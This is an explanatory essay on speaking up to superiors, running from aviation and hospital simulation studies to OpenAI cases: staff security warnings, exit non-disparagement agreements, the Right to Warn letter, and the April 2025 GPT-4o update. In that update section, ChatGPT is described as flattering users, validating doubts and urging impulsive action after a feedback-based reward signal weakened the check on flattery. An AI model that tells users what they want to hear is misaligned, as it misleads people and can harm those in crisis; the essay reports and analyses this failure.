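On ordinary flights, captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so the captain flies about half the time, but in the accidents the captain was flying more than 80% of the time. When the board kept only the 15 accidents least likely to be skewed toward captains flying, the captain was still flying in 13. The board drew no conclusion from this. One possible reason for the difference is that a captain who sees a first officer's error can correct it, while a first officer has to persuade the captain. Another is that flying takes attention. In a NASA simulator experiment that the board cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying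 the plane.

### Crew resource management

Airlines try to prevent such failures through crew resource management, which trains crews to use what everyone aboard knows. The training covers briefings, shared decisions and leadership, and it teaches junior pilots to press for the action they think is best, even if that causes conflict.

In 1993 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, recommended a three-part training program. Pilots first learn the ideas in a classroom. Full crews then practice in a simulator and watch themselves on video. After that, instructors and managers keep reinforcing the habits during ordinary flying. The agency warned that without refresher training, pilots' attitudes tended to revert to what they were before the first course.

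The NTSB noted that first officers in simulator sessions have nothing to challenge if the captain flies well, so it suggested that the flying pilot make some mistakes on purpose. It acknowledged that pilots might carry bad habits over to real flights, but thought the practice was worth that risk. Many first officers were getting no such practice at the time. In a 1993 pilots' union survey, three of eight large airlines did not give newly promoted first officers full-crew simulator training.

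The hospital experiments work much like the board's proposal, with an actor or a senior doctor making the deliberate mistake.

### How the senior person behaves

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports an experiment with 55 medical students, who learned to burn tissue before cutting it on a keyhole-surgery simulator. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half that their opinions mattered and told the others to do as he said and save their questions for next time. Later he told every student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 (82%) questioned him and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

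The study measured what students did, although its title refers to "willingness". The difference is very large considering that only a few sentences of conversation produced it. But the students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so they had little reason to doubt themselves. The discouraging script also came close to forbidding questions. Most senior people discourage juniors more mildly, which probably has a smaller effect.

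*Power and conflict* (2015) tested more ordinary behavior. Thirty-four anesthesia trainees faced a breathing emergency alongside an actor playing a senior anesthetist, who acted either strict or open and made four clearly wrong decisions. Raters scored how well each trainee challenged them. The median best score was 3.5 with the open senior and 3.0 with the strict one. If the senior's manner made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. With so few trainees, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not contradict the surgery experiment. Trainees challenged poorly in both groups, which suggests that an open manner in a senior is not enough to make juniors challenge errors well.

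Teams can also fail to stop a superior's error. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) gave 48 hospital teams a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician arrived and ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams complied more often when the actor came across as more hierarchical, but the researchers had not assigned that manner at random, so an actor may have become more domineering with teams that were already complying. The rate also differed between hospitals, which suggests that local habits matter.

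In another simulation, which Simply Psychology dates to 2022, 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watched an actor playing a senior anesthesiologist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight of them challenged him directly. Students who had more to keep track of challenged him more often, which the researchers had not expected.

In these experiments, 18% to 70% of people or teams failed to stop or challenge the error, and the share was even higher among Hofling's nurses. There is no general rate of silence, because the rate depends heavily on how obvious the error is and who is making it.

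Many juniors also object indirectly, which falls between silence and an open challenge. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (2024), obstetricians working with the researchers made deliberate errors of judgment or professionalism at five points in a simulated case. The midwives, nurses and junior doctors around them mostly objected indirectly. An indirect objection may be kinder to a frightened patient who can hear everything, and it sometimes works, but only if the senior person recognizes it. An earlier paper on the same simulation, *Maybe I’m not that approachable* (2022), argues that researchers have concentrated on making subordinates braver and have neglected what leaders do to keep them quiet.

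### Teaching people to challenge

The best-known technique is the two-challenge rule, which hospitals borrowed from aviation. A junior who sees a danger states the concern, and states it again if the senior person ignores it or answers inadequately. If that fails too, the junior takes over or gets help from someone who can. The rule makes the second attempt automatic, so the junior does not have to decide in the moment whether repeating the point would be rude. Nobody made that second attempt before the submarine and destroyer accidents.

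In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) tested the rule on 40 anesthesia trainees. The trainees did a simulated operation that gave them reasons to challenge senior colleagues, learned the rule in the discussion afterwards, and then did a second simulated operation. They challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time. No untrained group did both operations, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from guessing what the instructors were looking for.

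*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reported less encouraging results from a randomized experiment in Boston. In the experiment, 71 practicing anesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, 35 of them before a test scenario and 36 after it. The scenario included one problem caused by a surgeon, one by a nurse and one by a fellow anesthesiologist. The workshop made no significant difference to how participants responded to any of them. It may have been too short to change long-standing habits, and a sample of 71 could have missed a modest effect. The most common reasons participants gave for holding back included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions.

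Trainees may be easier to teach. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) compared anesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor with residents who had only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after test because both groups were trained, but in different things. However, the study shows only how residents behave in a simulator.

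Reviews of multiple studies report moderately positive results. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) pooled 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' speaking-up behavior but not their attitudes or confidence. Programs worked better when they had structured content, several teaching methods and enough time, which is consistent with the failure of the 50-minute workshop.

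The newest reviews are less useful on this question because they cover broader skills, which a student can improve without becoming more likely to contradict a surgeon. In *Fostering healthy work environments through interprofessional simulation*, Lopez and Kirkland-kyhn reviewed 30 studies published from 2010 to 2025 in which people from different health professions trained together. Most reported better teamwork and clearer communication. *Simulation-Based Training for Nursing Students to Improve Patient Safety* (2026) likewise found gains in communication, teamwork and incident reporting.

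The trial in *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* (2025) found no significant difference in speaking-up scores between 28 nursing students who had trained in virtual reality and 28 who had not.

Some hospitals have changed the conditions staff work in instead. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) describes a simple chart that showed nursing staff how to escalate a concern in real time. The paper concludes that communication training alone is not enough, although its evidence is a voluntary survey. In *From blame to learning* (2026), 70 head nurses learned about "just culture", the idea that managers should learn from honest mistakes and punish only recklessness. Afterwards, 400 staff nurses scored lower on a questionnaire about keeping silent. The result is promising because it came from training managers,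 but the staff may have learned which answers the hospital wanted.

### Psychological safety and the duty to speak

Researchers often attribute silence to a lack of psychological safety. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School popularized the term with *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as asking a basic question, admitting a mistake or disagreeing with the boss. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work. Psychological safety is a property of the team, so even a shy person can be on a psychologically safe one.

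Forceful backup is an obligation to speak up, while psychological safety is a belief that speaking up won't be punished. On a psychologically safe team, a nurse who notices a wrong dose expects no punishment for mentioning it, but may still leave it to somebody else. A sailor with a duty of backup has to mention an error even to a captain known to shout. Rickover's program seems to have had a strong duty of backup but, at least around Rickover himself, little psychological safety.

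An organization needs staff to have a duty to speak up and to believe that doing so is safe. If they have the duty but expect punishment, some of them will hide what they noticed, as sailors might after the Connecticut inquiry. Without the duty, even staff who feel safe will speak up only when they feel inclined to. Still, behavior can apparently change without a change in belief. The nurses in Chen and colleagues' review spoke up more after training but did not feel more confident. A Swiss trial of operating-room staff, summarized in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* (2026), compared simulator training with a video. The simulator group reported more willingness to speak up, but neither kind of training significantly changed psychological safety.

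Raising psychological safety deliberately has proved difficult. O'Donovan and McAuliffe, in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020), examined 14 attempts to improve it or related behavior in healthcare and found mixed results. Definitions also vary. Lopez and Kirkland-kyhn report gains in psychological safety, but they count self-confidence and leadership as part of it, and a nurse can have both without knowing how the surgeon will react to a challenge.

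### Fewer accidents

The experiments show that people in a simulator often fail to challenge an error, and that training can make them more likely to do so, at least when they are trainees and are tested soon afterwards. There is much less evidence that training prevents accidents. Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) noted at the start of their review of programs for nurses that there was little evidence that such training changes behavior or makes patients safer.

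It is hard to prove that crew resource management made flying safer, even though aviation looks like the obvious success story. The death rate per million passengers boarding American airliners fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but the training was still voluntary in the early 1990s, so it can hardly account for most of that fall. Accidents are also too rare for a good comparison between airlines that trained their crews and airlines that did not. Large American carriers had 52 fatal accidents in the 13 years to 1990, or four a year across the whole industry. The training could have only a limited effect in any case. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, found that pilots' performance helped cause only about 30% of 169 accidents at the major airlines.

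Counts of reported errors can mislead, even in hospitals, where harm is more common and should therefore be easier to study. In an earlier study, published in 1996, Edmondson found that better-led hospital wards recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A successful program could therefore make a hospital's error figures look worse.

Neily and colleagues (2010) compared surgical deaths, which are hard to hide, at 74 American veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training based on crew resource management and 34 that had not yet started. Annual mortality fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. When the researchers matched similar hospitals, the decline was about 50% greater at the trained ones, a statistically significant difference. This is probably the best evidence that this kind of training saves lives.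 But the hospitals were not randomly assigned. The program also included briefings and checklists, so the study can't show how many patients lived because a junior team member spoke up.

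## OpenAI staff warnings and exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

The nurses and trainees in those experiments had a few minutes to object to one person's mistake. The warnings that made employee speech an issue in AI were instead made in memos over months, mostly by staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that aimed to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. By early 2024 it was also a business worth $86 billion, and the nonprofit's board still oversaw the executives.

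### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. According to New York Times reporting carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. No customer data had been stolen, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

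Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo the year before about the company's security, which he thought was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, most of whom called it helpful. He seems to have received encouragement but not the reasoned answer a naval supervisor would have owed him.

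A few weeks later, he said, there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning. By his account, someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted to Patel that he could have been more diplomatic.

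Patel raised the company's likely defense with him, that he had gone outside the chain of command. That complaint would be fair if he had surprised his managers, but he had shown them the memo before taking it to the board. The board was also part of OpenAI and existed to supervise those managers, so OpenAI was treating internal escalation as misconduct.

Other people in the industry shared Aschenbrenner's worry about security. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a report that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. Gladstone's researchers spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many technical employees privately judged that their labs could not withstand a sustained effort by a sophisticated attacker to steal their work. Some had considered going public but expected to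 lose their influence over later decisions if they did. Gladstone did not say which lab each person worked for, so its report cannot confirm what Aschenbrenner said about OpenAI. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also worked on the safety team. The Information reported that the company accused both of leaking, but the publication could not establish what they had allegedly leaked.

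Aschenbrenner told Patel that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed for AGI. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the time. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the date was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its superalignment work.

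By Aschenbrenner's account, the investigation began with a company lawyer asking about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty and his conduct in November 2023. That month the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned, which he did within days. Aschenbrenner had not signed it. Investigators then went through his files and found the document, which was by then more than six months old. If he has the order right, OpenAI was investigating him before it knew about this leak. That looks suspicious, although OpenAI could easily have found this leak while investigating another.

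OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. He said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he already had a warning over the security memo.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A spokesperson later told the Times that OpenAI appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including the incident, which it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

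The two accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal could both be literally true. The document may have started the disciplinary case, and OpenAI may have fired him instead of warning him again because he already had a warning over the memo. In that case OpenAI's denial is misleading, because he would have kept his job without the memo. The notes of the dismissal meeting would probably settle this, but they are not public. Zvi sympathized with Aschenbrenner in *OpenAI #8* but reminded readers that they had heard only Aschenbrenner's side, and OpenAI's brief statement added little.

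The accounts of the security incident are harder to reconcile. Aschenbrenner said it happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he must already have been working at OpenAI, but the company said it was over before he arrived. The Times took him to mean the breach of early 2023. He may have meant a different incident, since according to a correction to Patel's transcript, an earlier link pointed to the wrong one. The correction does not identify the right one. OpenAI may therefore have rebutted a claim he never made, or he may have misremembered the order of events.

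His warning about security became public only after OpenAI had fired him. By then he had taken it to colleagues, senior managers and the board, the company's highest authority. He had sent the brainstorming document outside the company earlier, but for comments, not to raise an alarm. In June he published a 165-page paper on the future of AI, which he then turned into the investment thesis for a hedge fund, as Fortune (2025) reported.

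### What departing staff had to sign

Like many technology companies, OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that it issued as "units". Equity vests in stages, meaning employees earn the right to keep it by staying for a set time. People who leave normally assume they will keep their vested equity, just as they keep salary they have already received.

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI sent departing employees a letter giving them 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims, if they wanted to keep their vested equity units. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as saying that the release contained a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. An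 employee who refused to sign could lose pay already earned. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

People who signed the agreement could not mention it, so their colleagues still at OpenAI had trouble finding out about it before resigning. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon after Piper's reports, pointed out that many current employees had not known what was happening. The secrecy also made it hard to tell whether former employees who never criticized OpenAI had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

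### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned after gradually losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the release. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, estimates that he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, and turned down nearly $1 million. But his first equity was just short of vesting, so OpenAI was offering him something he had not yet earned. He told Patel that requiring a signature might be acceptable in a severance deal, but was "pretty rough" when the equity had already vested.

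Kokotajlo wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he made the decision because he wanted to be able to criticize the company later, although he did not yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He risked the money to remain free to state his opinions, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined and could not disclose what they covered.

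His worry about OpenAI's leadership is hard to trace from person to person, because he described a gradual loss of trust rather than a single rejected warning. The exit terms are easier to trace. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", as the blogger Hasnain quotes it. So some people at OpenAI knew of the problem about a month before the public did. Most employees could hardly have raised it internally, because they saw the papers only when they were leaving, and those who signed promised to keep them secret.

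Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, also resigned that May, and his departure drew attention to what former staff could say. He posted that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He had evidently argued his case within the company for a long time before making it public.

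### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologized the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Even if OpenAI never used the provision, the fear of losing equity could still keep people quiet.

Piper then published documents that cast doubt on the claim of ignorance. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day demand. According to Gizmodo, Altman had signed company documents, dated April 2023, that allowed OpenAI to use equity as leverage over former employees. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. In a declaration filed with a court in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to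 employees" about his knowledge of the practices. The declaration supported a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) noted that Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor.

On 22 May Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, less than a week after Piper's first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. Confidentiality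 obligations stayed in force.

This was a substantial retreat, and OpenAI made it quickly once the story was out. Kwon said that the company had been "working to fix this as quickly as possible", which may be true, but it had announced nothing in the month before publication. Outsiders also could not easily check how many people OpenAI released. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom five had publicly confirmed their release. The number released is probably much higher, since most people have no particular reason to announce it.

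### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, all formerly of OpenAI. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

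The signatories pointed out that AI companies knew much more than outsiders about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that under their confidentiality agreements they could complain only to the companies themselves.

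They added that ordinary whistleblower law would not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity. Suppose an engineer believes that her company tested a model for one week when it needed two months. If no law requires any testing, she may have no violation to report. If the company then fires her for telling a journalist, whistleblower law is unlikely to protect her, even if the model later does serious harm.

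The letter made four requests of companies. The first was that they not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested pay. The second was that they give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. The third was that they support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets. The fourth was that they not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

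That last request was by far the most demanding, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but held that employees should remain free to go to the public until then. The letter's weakness is that it named nobody to decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee and a company who disagree about whether a model is dangerous will probably also disagree about whether the process works.

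OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, which met part of the second request. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was skeptical of the signatories because they offered few specifics. In the accompanying New York Times interview, Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Readers could not tell whether the signatories had serious evidence they could not share or had little evidence. The independent organization in the second request could have examined the evidence without publishing it.

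### The case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. The 2023 hacker targeted employees' technical discussions, and Aschenbrenner himself urged OpenAI in his memo to guard its research better. An employee who publishes internal documents to warn the public may also help a foreign government or a competitor copy the model. Employees can misjudge what is sensitive, and staff may write less candidly about a model's faults if they expect a colleague to publish their words. Bloomberg noted that nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, and that OpenAI's employees objected mainly to the link between non-disparagement and their shares.

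These reasons support keeping information secret, but not banning criticism. A former employee can call OpenAI's leaders reckless without revealing how any model works. OpenAI in effect accepted that distinction in May 2024, when it gave up most of the non-disparagement terms and kept the confidentiality terms. Cases like that of the engineer with the shortened test are harder, because her criticism will convince nobody unless she reveals the details.

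### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

At least one anonymous whistleblower complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to act on the recently filed formal complaint. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter and was the first to report on it, on 13 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press (2024).

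SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible violations of securities law, though the agency does not judge whether AI models are safe. A company can break the rule merely by having employees sign a contract that would discourage such reports. According to Whistleblower Network News, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited an earlier case in which the SEC had penalized the contractor KBR over its confidentiality agreements. Their firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, called OpenAI's contracts illegal in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), although no court or regulator had found that they were.

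The complaint fits the Right to Warn letter's argument fairly well. Under existing law, these whistleblowers had a case about gag clauses, but they would have had a much weaker one about a model they considered dangerous if it broke no rule.

Since the whistleblowers were anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether they had first complained inside OpenAI. They had less reason to do so than Aschenbrenner did, because an employee who thinks a contract unlawfully stops people from contacting a regulator should not have to ask the company first. OpenAI had also withdrawn most of the non-disparagement terms more than five weeks before the letter, so the lawyers mainly wanted the SEC to investigate the old agreements and check that the company's fixes complied with the rule.

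Grassley's staff spoke with OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. In a follow-up letter, Grassley (2024) gave the company until 15 August to say whether it had removed the restrictive terms and to provide the new wording. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to be public. AIWI says that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's law protecting AI whistleblowers and a similar bill in Congress, but acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

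## Three OpenAI decisions and the doubts that came before them

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo objected to how OpenAI's leaders ran the company, so no single decision could have settled their concerns. Three later cases were closer to a watch at sea, because in each OpenAI faced a specific decision and some of its staff had doubts beforehand. In April 2025, it released a ChatGPT update that had made some testers uneasy. In June 2025, it chose not to tell police about a user who later killed eight people. In September 2026, it shelved a new model that had done badly in tests.

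### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept adjusting the model's personality through further training. During this training, the model answers many prompts and OpenAI scores the answers on several "reward signals", such as correctness and safety. Answers that score well become more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI wrote in its 2 May postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

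The updated model's replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such replies could harm someone in a mental health crisis, though they merely irritate someone drafting an email.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's skills and personality, along with separate safety tests. It had also given the model to a small number of users to see whether they preferred it to the old one. Experienced staff had spent a lot of time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered people trying to use the model to hurt others. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

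The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Nobody seems to have connected the testers' concerns to the risk of sycophancy before the release.

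OpenAI decided that the trial users' reaction outweighed the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the release reached a great many people even in a few days.

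Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks. OpenAI's description of its process supports him. The testers talk to each model to catch problems that the tests and trials might miss, so good results on those cannot show that the testers are wrong. The user trial was especially weak evidence in this case because people tend to like a model that flatters them.

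Still, the testers' unease is much easier to interpret now than it was in April 2025. OpenAI meant the update to improve the model's manner with users, so testers would have expected some change in tone, and OpenAI thought it would be fairly subtle. The postmortem doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out fine. If they said something similar about every update, a manager had little reason to stop this one.

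But OpenAI could have taken a much smaller step than cancelling the launch. A manager could have asked the testers which conversations had felt wrong, then tried a few dozen prompts from users who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash. The postmortem describes a choice between releasing the update and withholding it because of "subjective flags" alone. OpenAI seems not to have investigated the testers' hunch, much as the officers on USS Connecticut disregarded their soundings.

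The postmortem refers to the decision-makers only as "we", so it doesn't show who overruled the testers or whether that person had to give them a reason. It is also OpenAI's own account of its mistake, but it is probably reliable on the central point, since the company had little incentive to claim falsely that it had ignored a warning.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on "qualitative signals", such as testers' impressions, even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These were sensible changes, and the commitment on qualitative signals addressed the mistake directly. But OpenAI did not say how strong an impression had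 to be to block a launch, and it left the decision with the company rather than giving any tester the power to halt one.

### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She had already killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. Around two dozen other people were injured, Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* for the American broadcaster NPR.

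In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, she described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. The Wall Street Journal revealed that discussion after the shooting.

OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a spokesperson quoted by The Decoder. The company concluded that her activity did not meet that standard. It banned her account but did not contact the police until after the shooting. By then she had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about at the time.

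Other outlets' summaries of the Journal's report disagree on the most important point, which is who decided not to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributed the decision to management, and Futurism (2026) wrote that employees had urged the company to warn the police and its leaders had declined. But Fortune (2026) wrote that the group of about a dozen staff had debated the question and decided against it. The difference matters because if managers made the decision, they overruled a challenge from people who had read the conversations, whereas if the staff made it themselves, they may have judged badly but nobody senior silenced them.

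### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to the new complaints, the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision.

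Kwon, the strategy chief who had signed one of OpenAI's exit letters, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and that public relations played no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a report to the police, which matters more here than Lehane's involvement.

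Neither side's account settles the question. One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Kwon was defending his own company and teams that report to him. Internal messages from June 2025 could show who recommended what, and the lawsuits may eventually make them public.

On either account, somebody above the investigators could overrule them. It is harder to establish whether those people had to explain their decision. OpenAI gave its reason publicly only after the shooting. The managers did most of what the Navy asks of a superior who rejects a challenge if they looked closely at the conversations and then gave the staff the same reason in June 2025, but not if they just announced the decision.

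### The case for not calling the police

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* described the dilemma as balancing public safety against people's privacy from corporate and government surveillance. The privacy argument is stronger than it may look after eight deaths, because OpenAI had to choose a rule for all its users.

If one ChatGPT user in a million wrote something about violence each week that alarmed a reviewer, 500 million weekly users would mean 500 people a week, or about 26,000 a year. The true figure may be quite different, but many of these people would be writing crime novels, describing a video game or venting about an ex-husband. A report to the police could bring armed officers to the home of a teenager who never meant to hurt anyone, and might leave that teenager with a police file.

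Reporting can also discourage people from confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its GPT-4o postmortem that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice. If they expect the company to pass their worst thoughts to the police, some will stop sharing them, including people whom a good answer might have steered toward help. Requiring a credible and imminent danger keeps reports rare.

However, an automated system had already flagged this account, employees had read its conversations, and OpenAI had found them serious enough for a ban. Reporting only the accounts that trained investigators considered credible threats would affect far fewer people than reporting every angry message. The ban also had a drawback, because it closed the one account that OpenAI knew to watch.

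The rule for calling the police required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the word "imminent" probably mattered most. The shooting came eight months later, so leaders who thought in June that an attack was not imminent were arguably right. The investigators could also have been right that the threat was credible. Both groups could therefore have read the conversations accurately and still disagreed about whether to call the police.

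The petty officer in the invented submarine example could cite a written limit to support her objection. At OpenAI the written limit counted against the people who were worried, so they would have had to persuade the company that its threshold was wrong, which is much harder than pointing out that someone has crossed it.

Nobody in June 2025 could have known that this user would kill people. To judge the decision fairly, one would have to compare her conversations with those from other banned accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. If hers stood out, the decision looks poor even without hindsight. If dozens of others looked the same, it makes more sense to criticize the rule than the decision. It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report.

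Altman apologized to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", Fortune reported. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and ChatGPT's responses to signs of distress. In a blog post that month, it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is very close to the threshold it applied in 2025, so any change in when it calls the police would have to come mainly from how its staff interpret it.

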